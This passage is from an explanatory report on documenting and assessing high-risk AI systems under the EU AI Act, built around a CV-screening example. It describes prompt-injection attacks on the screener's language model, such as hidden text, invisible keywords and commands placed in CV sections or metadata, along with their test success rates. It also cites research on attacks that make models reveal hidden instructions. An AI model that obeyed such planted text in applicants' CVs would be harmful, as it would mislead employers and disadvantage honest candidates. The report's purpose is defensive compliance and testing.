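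Retraining almost always changes accuracy slightly, so the meaning of "affects compliance" matters. Recital 128 covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. The article's wording is narrower and takes precedence. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, suggests that Commission guidelines should base the test on whether performance, bias or robustness changes significantly, or whether new functions create new risks.

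CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that buys a screener assessed for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it for internal promotions too, adds performance reviews and attendance records, and has it analyse candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. Since the retailer made the change, it would become the provider of the modified system and take on a provider's duties. CERRE leaves four smaller changes open, for which the definition suggests these answers:

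| Change | Probable answer |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the screener for all its vacancies | Substantial if the assessed purpose was limited to entry-level shop jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Not substantial if the provider planned this and the results stay within its limits |
| The retailer adjusts scoring weights and the cut-off in the vendor's interface | Not substantial if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
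| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Likely to be substantial if accuracy changes markedly and the original assessment did not cover the replacement |

Retraining that a provider plans in advance may not count as a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The page does not yet include the 2026 amendments to the article, so providers should check the wording in the Official Journal. Providers that retrain a system by hand can rely on Article 3(23), which excludes changes that the initial assessment foresaw or planned.

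"We may update the model when necessary" determines nothing in advance. A usable plan for the CV screener would be more specific:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What may change | The weights of the ranking model, through retraining every six months on the latest 12 months of applications |
| What stays fixed | Occupations, languages, file types, text extractor and underlying language model |
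| Tests | The original test sets, newly labelled applications, and a fresh round of hidden-text attacks |
| Limits | At least 70% of suitable candidates found under every condition tested, and fewer than 1% of weak CVs lifted into the top 50 by hidden text |
| If a version fails | Keep the old version if it still meets the limits, and otherwise suspend automatic ranking |

The provider can assess its retraining procedure before the future models exist. It could apply the retraining rules to its data as they stood at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and test each resulting model on data from the following year. If any of the three models misses a limit, the provider needs to change the plan before the initial assessment.

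CERRE notes that a broad plan means more work at the start and fewer new assessments later. The provider must have assessed the risks of everything the plan allows, which limits how broad it can be. If a change turns out to be substantial, the provider may not have to redo the whole assessment. CERRE reports that the Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

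An update that stays within its plan can still impair another provider's system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second, from a different vendor, to watch for deterioration on the ward. The second applies stricter alarm thresholds to patients whom the first rates as high-risk. The first vendor then carries out a planned recalibration on newer data, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. If this reduces the share of patients rated high-risk from 20% to 10%, a tenth of all patients lose the stricter thresholds, although the ward system itself has not changed. The PSI for the risk rating would be only 0.08, below the customary alarm level. Article 72 requires monitoring to include interaction with other AI systems where relevant, so the ward system's provider should list the risk rating as a dependency and arrange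 to be told of every update before the hospital installs it.

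## Writing the technical documentation

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to demonstrate that the system meets the high-risk requirements, clearly enough for an authority to assess compliance. Along with the test results, readers need to see which requirement each result supports.

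### What goes in the file

Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke does not name adversarial inputs or distribution shift, so the provider has to put its evidence on them under several points. The table below lists those points beside the headings in clause 12 of CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard and the robustness content that AESIA recommends in Guide 10. Only the second column is binding, and for hiring systems it becomes binding on 2 December 2027.

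| Content | Binding: AI Act | Draft: prEN 18282 | Guidance: AESIA Guide 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and conditions of use | Annex IV, points 1(a) and 3 | 12.2 Circumstances | Ranges for inputs, outputs and adjustable settings |
| Weaknesses, attackers and risks | Points 3 and 5 | 12.3 Vulnerabilities, 12.4 Threats, 12.5 Risks | Not listed |
| Metrics, and why they suit the system | Points 2(g) and 4 | 12.6 Technical measures and testing | How to obtain and interpret each metric |
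| Thresholds | Article 9(8), recorded under point 5 | 12.6 | Lowest acceptable value for each metric |
| Test procedures, test data, logs and signed reports | Point 2(g) | 12.6 | New results after each relevant change |
| Safeguards | Points 2(h) and 3 | 12.6 | A way to alert a person or stop the system |
| Trade-offs | Point 2(b) | No separate heading | Trade-offs tested, and what the provider guarantees |
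| Planned and past changes | Points 2(f) and 6 | No separate heading | Updates after retraining or a change of setting |
| Standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Point 7 | No separate heading | Not listed |
| Monitoring plan | Point 9 | No separate heading | How to monitor each metric |
| Instructions for use | Point 1(h) and Article 13 | 12.7 Instructions for use | Explanations for everyone who monitors the system |

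Point 2(g) requires "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The word "all" means that a provider cannot leave out reports of tests the system failed.

Under point 7, the provider lists the harmonised standards it applied from those cited in the Official Journal. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it meets the requirements. A provider that follows EN 18286, the quality management standard, must still document its means of compliance even though it has applied a standard, because Article 17(1)(e) requires this wherever harmonised standards do not cover all the requirements. No cited standard covers Article 15 yet, so every provider must describe its own solutions for robustness and cybersecurity.

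AESIA uses the word "shall" for much of its list, although the guide is not binding. Its advice on certifying robustness is weak because AESIA suggests licences such as the Hippocratic License and RAIL, which restrict what people may do with software but don't show how well a screener ranks CVs.

### Documenting someone else's model

Point 2(a) covers pre-trained components from other companies, such as the language model in a CV screener. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on how to document such a system. They point out that the model's supplier only has to give its customers the high-level information in Annex XII of the Act. The fuller description in Annex XI, which includes the training process and the reasons for the main design choices, goes only to the Commission's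 AI Office and national authorities. They find that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models leaves most of this gap open.

The provider can fill part of the gap with its own tests, as long as it records the exact model version, because results for one model may not hold for another. Baxi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 consistently responded more to injected text, while GPT-4o-mini resisted plain self-promotion fairly well but was more vulnerable to instructions. The written agreement with the supplier should therefore require notice before any model update.

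Templates can help a provider find missing entries. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 questions. One question is whether the provider has identified events in third-party systems that could cause errors, and the suggested evidence includes version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual outputs. *TechOps* (2025) offers a template for a whole application, including how its models and other software fit together. This is useful for documenting the risk from hidden text, which causes harm even when each component works correctly. Buscemi and colleagues recommend linking design specifications to the risks and requirements they address. But a template does not determine how strong the evidence has to be, so a provider could answer all 488 questions after testing its screener on only ten CVs.

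### Instructions for use, logs and retention

The instructions for use are part of the technical documentation and also go to every deployer. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in them. Article 13(3) also requires the provider to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it has tested and that the deployer can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. A new applicant pool is one such circumstance, so this is the closest the Act comes to requiring a warning about distribution shift. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups and specifications for input data.

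Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act specifies individual log entries only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a CV screener has to choose its own. For each CV, it could record:

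- the time and the versions of the model and text extractor;
- the score and rank, or the reason for withholding a score;
- any mismatch between the extracted text and the visible page;
- whether a recruiter overruled the system.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the system's purpose may call for longer. Test logs, however, are part of the technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years after placing the system on the market. The Act does not specify whether the ten years run from the sale of a version's first copy or its last. A provider can avoid the problem by counting from the last sale.

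The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the documentation doesn't have to include the real CVs used in testing. Annex IV requires information about the test data and their main characteristics, not the data themselves. The provider can therefore delete the CVs when data protection law requires it and keep the counts and descriptions. It won't then be able to repeat the same test, so it should also build a set of invented CVs that it can keep.

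### The simplified form for smaller firms

The original Act let small and medium-sized enterprises provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. In July 2026, the European Union extended this option to small mid-caps, which are too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises but have fewer than 750 employees. Firms that choose this option must use the Commission's form. The Commission does not appear to have published the form by early December 2026, so for now these firms should work from the full annex.

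The form will simplify how a firm presents the information, but the firm must still cover every element of Annex IV. For example, a start-up with eight employees will have to show how its screener handles hidden text. Notified bodies, the organisations that assess some high-risk systems, must accept the form. The amendment contains no such requirement for authorities, which can request all the information they need under Article 21.

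### Claims, evidence and doubts

Annex IV lists what a provider must include in the technical documentation but does not specify how to connect the items. A provider can connect them with an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The AI Act does not require assurance cases, but engineers already use them for products such as medical devices.

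Suppose the claim is that hidden text lifts fewer than 1% of weak CVs into the top 50, and the evidence is a test that found a lower rate. The argument depends on at least four further statements:

1. The tested attacks include those that applicants are likely to use.
2. The testers searched at least as hard as a real attacker would.
3. The tested CVs resemble those that employers receive.
4. The tested version is the one on sale.

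If any of these is false, the claim may be wrong even though the test result is correct. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or its argument. For example, the claim that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, *Defeater Cards*, 2026).

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends gathering evidence for and against each doubt about a claim. The team can set aside a doubt that the evidence refutes, but has to change the argument or the system if the evidence sustains it. A team that starts with the doubts most likely to defeat the claim may find out sooner that it should take a system offline.

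Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording doubts. The criteria cover, among other things, the reason for each doubt, the affected component, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt the team to reconsider it. They also recommend keeping rejected doubts on record, because a reviewer may want to know why they were rejected. They have tried their record card in only two case studies and have not run user studies, so it is unclear whether the cards lead to better decisions.

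### Assurance cases for adversarial robustness

*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024), from the fortiss institute in Munich and IBM Research, applies assurance cases to Article 15(5). It identifies 23 duties in the Act related to safety, security or robustness, 15 of which apply to providers of high-risk systems. Its example argument concerns unusual combinations of characters that can make a language model reveal hidden instructions. In this example, the provider starts with a fixed filter, refines it by testing, and may eventually retrain the model. A structured database links each attack and defence to the legal duty, so engineers can see which part of the argument a new attack affects. The paper describes this as work in progress, and people still have to write the arguments by hand.

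*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) sets out two assurance cases, one for computer code and one for ordinary language. It places safeguards in five layers, from the screen where a user enters text to the person or program that uses the output, and adds a sixth for tracking and reporting incidents. Software tests can check whether a translated program still works, but ordinary language has no equivalent test. The case for ordinary language therefore relies on filters for suspicious inputs and records the attacks that may still get through.

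The paper realistically assumes that some attacks will succeed and that the provider must keep revising its case, but neither example includes a measured success rate. A provider could draw the same diagram for a filter that stops 99% of attacks and one that stops 10%. The paper also leaves open whether wrongly blocking a legitimate input counts as a failure. It must count as one for a CV screener, because the person blocked may be an honest applicant.

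### An illustrative file for a CV screener

The entries below show how a provider could document one claim about manipulated CVs and one about applicants from a new country. **All numbers, dates and versions are invented.** A "weak CV" is one that recruiters judged unsuitable and whose unaltered version the system ranks outside the top 50.

| | Manipulated CVs | Applicants from Poland |
|---|---|---|
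| Claim | Hidden text rarely moves a weak CV into the top 50. | The system finds most suitable candidates with Polish university degrees who apply in English. |
| Threshold, set 1 February 2027 | Fewer than 1% of weak CVs, with 95% confidence. In a test of 1,000 CVs, at most 4 may succeed. | At least 70% of suitable candidates for each type of qualification, with the whole 95% interval above 70%. |
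| Test of version 4.3, March 2027 | 1,000 weak CVs from 100 past vacancies. 16 fixed attacks on each, then up to 500 attempts by testers who saw the scores and knew the safeguards. | Polish CVs that the developers had not used. Three recruiters judged them without seeing the scores. |
| Result | 3 CVs entered the top 50 (0.3%, 95% upper bound 0.8%). Pass. | University degrees: 153 of 180 found (85%, interval 79–89%). Pass. Vocational diplomas: 33 of 60 found (55%, interval 42–67%). Fail. |
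| Safeguard | The model receives only text visible on the page. If other text is present, the system withholds the score and a recruiter reads the CV. This affected 24 of 2,000 honest CVs (1.2%, interval 0.8–1.8%). | The system gives no score to CVs with a Polish vocational diploma, and a recruiter reads them. In a new sample, it recognised 191 of 200 such CVs (96%, interval 92–98%). |
| Remaining risk | Very pale text can still reach the model. A better attack may succeed more often. The system does not detect visible lies. | About 1 in 20 CVs with a vocational diploma still gets an unreliable score. The others may wait longer for a decision. |
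| Sentence for deployers | "In tests, hidden text moved 3 of 1,000 weak CVs into the top 50. Open the original CV before inviting anyone, especially for places 41 to 50." | "The system does not score applicants with Polish vocational diplomas. Read their CVs before you close the shortlist." |
| Signed | Head of testing, 12 April 2027 | Head of testing, 12 April 2027 |

The 16 fixed attacks come from *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), which combines four kinds of attack with four positions in the CV. The attacks use commands, invisible keywords, invented experience, or hidden text that contradicts the employer's job requirements. Testers place them at the start or end of the "About" section, in the file's metadata, or at the end of the CV. Hidden qualifications belong in the test because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, they can influence the score whatever the system's design, while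 a command works only if the system has a particular weakness.

In this example, none of the fixed attacks succeeded. The three successes came from the testers' own attempts, on CVs that had started between places 51 and 200. That group contained 250 of the 1,000 CVs, so its success rate was 1.2%, with an upper bound of about 3%. The claim still meets its threshold because the threshold applies to all weak CVs, but the provider should report the weaker result near the cut-off. Baxi and colleagues advise extra scrutiny near decision thresholds, which is why the sentence for deployers mentions places 41 to 50.

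The provider could record the doubt about pale text under the six questions that Gohar and colleagues use:

| Question | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| What? | Some text is too pale for people to notice but dark enough for the software to read. |
| Who? | Outside security testers raised the doubt, and a developer reproduced it. |
| When? | 9 March 2027, during the attack tests on version 4.3 |
| Where? | The text-recognition step, for PDF files |
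| Why? | The argument assumed that the model receives only text a recruiter can see. All three successful attacks contradict this. |
| How? | Doubt sustained. The argument now claims only that text below a minimum contrast does not reach the model. Test again whenever the text-recognition software changes. |

The provider had decided before the test to report the Polish applicants' results separately for each type of qualification. The combined result, 186 of 240 or 78% (interval 72–82%), would have passed.

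### The same entries written badly

A provider could have the same system and the same test results but document them like this:

| Manipulated CVs | Weak entry | Assessor's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "The system resists manipulation." | There is no failure rate or confidence level, so no test could show that the claim is false. |
| Test | "We tested known prompt injections." | Which version, how many attempts, and did the attacks include hidden skill lists? Did the testers know the safeguards? |
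| Result | "The system blocked 99.7% of attacks." | Is this a share of attempts or of CVs? |
| Safeguard | "The model has instructions to ignore hidden text." | How often does it follow them, and what happens to honest applicants whose files contain hidden text? |
| Remaining risk | "Low." | Which attacks still work? |
| Sentence for deployers | "Users should remain vigilant." | What should a recruiter look for, and what should they do about it? |

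The system could pass or fail depending on whether the 99.7% refers to attempts or CVs. The testers made as many as 500,000 attempts, 500 on each of 1,000 CVs. If the system blocked 99.7% of the attempts, as many as 1,500 succeeded, which is enough to get every CV into the top 50 at least once. If the figure refers to CVs, only three got in.

| Applicants from Poland | Weak entry | Assessor's objection |
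|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "High accuracy for EU applicants." | How high, and for which applicants? |
| Test | "We tested on a random 20% of our data." | How many of those CVs were Polish, and had the developers used similar ones? |
| Result | "92% accuracy." | If one applicant in ten is suitable, a system that rejects everyone is 90% accurate. |
| Safeguard | "We monitor for drift." | What does the provider measure, and who acts at what value? |
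| Remaining risk | "None identified." | Did anyone check the results for each type of qualification? |
| Sentence for deployers | "Results may vary by region." | In which regions, and by how much? |

Neither set of weak entries has a date or signature, so the assessor also cannot tell whether the provider set the thresholds before testing.

### How much attack detail to give deployers

Employers need enough information about attacks to protect honest applicants, but dishonest applicants could use the same information. The provider should assume that applicants can read the instructions for use. Annex VIII requires the provider to submit the instructions when it registers the system in an EU database, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control. Article 71 makes most of that database public, so a CV-writing service could read them without buying the product.

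To meet Article 13, the provider should still disclose that hidden text can work and how often it succeeded in tests. Recruiters who have never heard of the trick are unlikely to check for it, and secrecy would do little to stop applicants, who have been hiding text in CVs for years.

A general description of the safeguards should also be safe to publish if the provider tested them properly. In the example, the testers knew that the system compares the extracted text with the visible page, so the 0.3% success rate already reflects attacks by people who knew this. If the provider fears that publishing the description would make attacks much easier, it should repeat the test with attackers who have that information.

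The instructions for use should not explain how to carry out a working attack. Recruiters do not need the exact contrast limit or the wording that got three weak CVs into the top 50. Those details belong in the technical documentation, which authorities must treat as confidential. An employer's security team may need some of them to test its own installation, and the provider can share them under a confidentiality agreement.

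For systems that continue to learn, AESIA recommends a public database of lessons from failures. Such a database suits problems like the one with Polish vocational diplomas, because the information helps employers and is of little use to an attacker. If an attack still works, the provider should tell deployers about the attack's effect and how to limit the harm, but publish how it works only after fixing the weakness.

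A customer that substantially modifies the screener and becomes its new provider needs more than the instructions for use. The amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to pass on known limitations and failure modes, where relevant, and to give targeted access for testing. An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk system, but this exception is little help to the maker of a CV screener because the screener is already high-risk.

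## How the evidence is checked and challenged

Most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own technical documentation, and no outsider has to read it before the system goes on sale. A court or a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products, may ask for it later. Some biometric systems and many Annex I products, however, need an outside assessor before sale.

### The assessment routes in Article 43

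Article 43 of the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, assigns a route to each type of system:

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including hiring and credit | Internal control by the provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Internal control or a notified body if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise a notified body |
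| Annex I products | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

The 2026 amendment rewrote the rules for Annex I products and left the others alone.

Under internal control, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and its development process and monitoring against that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. The provider of a CV screener follows this route whether or not a harmonised standard exists.

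### Biometric systems without a robustness standard

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive traits. It excludes systems that only verify identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their own passport.

A notified body must assess these systems if harmonised standards "do not exist" and there are no common specifications, or if the provider has applied the standards only in part. Every provider currently needs this assessment, because Article 43(1) concerns the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which no cited standard covers yet. The only cited standard, EN 18286, supports Article 17.

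If the Official Journal has cited a cybersecurity standard but no robustness standard by December 2027, it will be less clear whether a provider of a biometric system needs a notified body. The better reading is that it does, because it would have no standard to apply for robustness. A provider could argue that the biometric rule requires less than the rule for Annex I products, since only the latter refers to standards "covering all requirements". If a notified body is needed, it would assess the whole system, because Article 43 limits the assessment to one part only where the Official Journal has cited a standard with a restriction.

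The robustness standard has no public draft, so a company that plans to sell face recognition in December 2027 should book a notified body now. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

### Annex I products after the amendment

The assessor of an Annex I product must now examine the quality management system that Article 17 requires of the provider, as well as the AI system. If a product also falls under Annex III, the provider follows the product's own assessment procedure.

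Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer with a high-risk AI system can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. This option is therefore unavailable if no standard or common specification covers robustness. Under the same paragraph, manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment "only because" the product contains a high-risk AI system. This preserves a choice that the product law already offers, but does not remove the condition on standards.

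### What an assessor may demand

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the powers of notified bodies, and the European Commission's *Article 74* page those of market surveillance authorities, which also have powers under the EU's general market surveillance regulation:

| | Notified body | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Technical documentation and quality management records | All documentation |
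| Data | Training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires | The same |
| Tests | May require more tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it | May obtain the product under a cover identity and examine it |
| Inside the system | The trained model and its parameters, after all other reasonable means have failed | Source code, if necessary to assess conformity and if checks based on the provider's data and documents have failed or proved insufficient |
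| Premises | Access and periodic audits | Unannounced inspections |

A gradient attack needs the model's weights, which a notified body may get only as a last resort. But the notified body can require the provider to run the attack. It could specify how much the attack may change each input, the number of steps and the number of restarts, then check the results for signs that the search for adversarial inputs was weak.

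An authority can test a CV screener without the provider's help. It could open an employer account under another name and upload weak CVs with hidden lists of skills. If 30 of 300 (10%) reached the top 50 and the provider's documentation reported a rate of 0.3%, the provider would have to explain the difference.

Authorities can also ask for the test data, so a provider that has deleted the real CVs should be able to show when and why it did so.

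A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation too. Under the 2026 amendment, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether a screener discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test.

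### Which authority, and what fines

The responsible authority depends on the product. Financial supervisors normally oversee banks' credit models, and the existing product authorities oversee medical devices. The amendment makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for overseeing many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the AI Office would oversee a CV screener that a company builds on its own language model, but a national authority would oversee one that a start-up builds on the same model.

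A provider that breaches its duties, including the duty to meet Article 15, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* page. The maximum fine for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. In both cases, the cap is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. The amendment extended the lower cap to small mid-caps. These firms must stay within a limit on employees and have either turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

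| Provider | Turnover | Maximum for breaching provider duties | Maximum for misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Start-up | €2 million | €60,000 | €20,000 |

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For the large company in the table, that is about €274,000 a day.

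### Whether the assessors are ready

Member states were due to designate their authorities by August 2025, but delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Union's amendment does not give the number of authorities or notified bodies. The Future of Life Institute tracks designations by country, and in June 2026 it still described its overview as a work in progress.

An authority may be legally established but still unable to test AI systems. In Germany, the implementing law has cleared the Bundesrat, the upper house, and puts most market surveillance under the Federal Network Agency. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed this in its statement *KI-MIG* but called for the agency to build up its capacity quickly.

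Each notified body may assess only the types of system for which a state has designated it, so the total number of bodies would not tell a provider much. The amendment introduced codes for these types. To assess face recognition, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for image and video systems. AI agents fall under a separate code for emerging technologies. A provider should therefore search the Commission's public database for notified bodies designated for all the codes that cover its system.

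For Annex I products, bodies already designated under a product law may temporarily assess high-risk AI if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's recital, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for these products apply in August 2028. The article itself sets only the application deadline. It is therefore unclear whether a body whose application is still pending could issue certificates in August 2028, and manufacturers should ask their assessment body about its plans.

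### A framework for technical checks

Without a full set of standards, two assessors could check the same system in very different ways. In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues, from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, proposed a common structure that divides the Act's obligations into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 checks. Each check is either a control, which examines procedures and safeguards, or a test, which examines behaviour. They also label each check by whether it concerns the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

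Seven checks cover robustness and safety under Article 15. The researchers applied the framework to an AI system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network:

| Check | Type | Entry for the Scania system |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Test | Tested early models under heavy simulated traffic |
| Drift detection | Test | Monitor network traffic for changes, for example after a firmware update |
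| Deliberate faults in a realistic environment | Test | None |
| Backup components | Control | Fall back to simpler rules or human monitoring |
| Red teaming | Test | Tested with artificial attacks, including manipulated messages of the kind that synchronise clocks |
| Handover to a person | Control | A person verifies detections with low confidence |
| Calibration | Test | Report confidence intervals and allow adjustable thresholds |

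The case study covers a real system, but it shows only that the framework can organise evidence about that system. Buscemi and colleagues report no detection rates or attack success rates. Some entries describe completed work and others give instructions for future work, so the table cannot show whether the system would pass. The calibration entry cites confidence intervals and adjustable thresholds, but neither shows that the system is calibrated, for example that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

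The framework sets no pass marks and is not meant to prescribe methods. Its question about attacks is whether the provider conducts adversarial testing, with no detail on what the attacker knows or how many attempts are made. A provider could answer yes after trying ten published prompts. An assessor can use the framework to spot missing topics, but needs the methods described in earlier sections to judge whether a test was hard enough.

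### What trials have shown so far

Regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which companies develop and test systems with an authority's advice, have produced plenty of guidance but few published measurements. Spain started one early, and AESIA's practical guides grew out of it. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* offers non-binding recommendations for use until harmonised standards arrive, and AESIA planned to update it after the 2026 amendment. AESIA does not appear to have published robustness results for the participating systems, so outsiders cannot tell how many failed or what it accepted as a pass.

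The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment gave other countries more time to set up sandboxes, moving the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The rules for hiring systems apply four months later. A company that completes a sandbox receives a report that authorities and notified bodies must take into account in its favour, but it still needs a conformity assessment.

The EU also funds testing and experimentation facilities, where companies can try AI products in realistic settings. Buscemi and colleagues expect these facilities to become more important in sandboxes, and argue that results from different facilities will be comparable only if they share a structure. No comparable results on attacks or distribution shift appear to be public yet.

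LNE, France's national testing laboratory, has certified companies' AI processes since 2021. Its certificate covers how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI, so it does not show how often a particular product fails.

Assessors of medical devices have the most experience with outside review. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expects in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that notified bodies will need access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, independent datasets for additional tests. The sepsis model described earlier shows why such access is needed, since it did much worse in an outside hospital's test than its developer had reported. The position paper does not report results from AI Act assessments, and the duties for medical AI start only in August 2028.

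### Do providers choose easy tests?

A provider that assesses itself chooses the attacks, the test data and the pass mark, and profits if the system passes, so it can get a flattering result without cheating. The retests by Tramèr and colleagues showed that even researchers whose work is peer-reviewed can overestimate their own defences. A company under pressure to release a product has less reason to search hard for failures, and internal control involves no outside reviewer.

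Defenders of the system reply that an outside assessor would not necessarily do better. The Act's recitals cite the current experience of product certifiers as a reason to limit third-party assessment, at least at first, and few of those certifiers have run adaptive attacks on language models. Providers also choose and pay their notified body. Annex VII forbids them to submit the same application to two bodies at once, but they can still pick the one they expect to be most lenient.

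Authorities can also check the evidence later and fine the provider, but this deters large companies more than small ones. Suppose a provider can save €40,000 by leaving adaptive attacks out of its tests. For the start-up in the table above, the maximum fine is €60,000, so the expected fine exceeds the saving only if the chance of having to pay it is above two in three. For the large company, the threshold is one in 1,500. An order to withdraw the product could cost the start-up far more than the fine, but both penalties depend on the authority having the staff to investigate.

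The criticism is strongest for adversarial inputs, where the result depends on the tester's effort, and for small providers in countries with weak supervision. It is weaker where a customer can easily repeat the test, as an employer can by ranking its own past applicants. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to other Annex III systems without a new law, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. A provider can answer much of the criticism by paying outside testers and agreeing in advance to put their full report in the file.

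### How the evidence may reach a court

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies through national law to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products. The directive treats software as a product, and an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

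Suppose a hospital's AI system fails to warn of sepsis and a patient suffers lasting organ damage. The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as records of six hours of worsening symptoms without an alarm.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. This could include test reports, results for each hospital and monitoring data.
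3. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the patient shows a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Article 15 of the AI Act could serve as a mandatory safety requirement once it applies to the product, which will be August 2028 at the earliest for medical AI. Until then, the patient would have to rely on medical-device law.

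If a product is defective, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced because someone exploited a weakness in the system. Distribution shift is harder to judge, because a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within its control. Monitoring data showing months of falling performance could therefore be the injured person's best evidence.

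In many countries, the manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A published paper showing how to break the same defence against adversarial inputs would undermine that argument.

Most rejected job applicants cannot use the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost job opportunity or discrimination as such. An applicant would normally have to sue under equality or data protection law, where the provider's results for each group could still be relevant evidence.

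A provider takes a risk if it records fewer failed tests in case a claimant obtains them. Annex IV requires all test reports, an authority can fine a provider for an incomplete answer, and a court may presume a defect if evidence is missing. A report of a failed test, followed by a documented repair and a passed retest, is easier to defend than a missing report.
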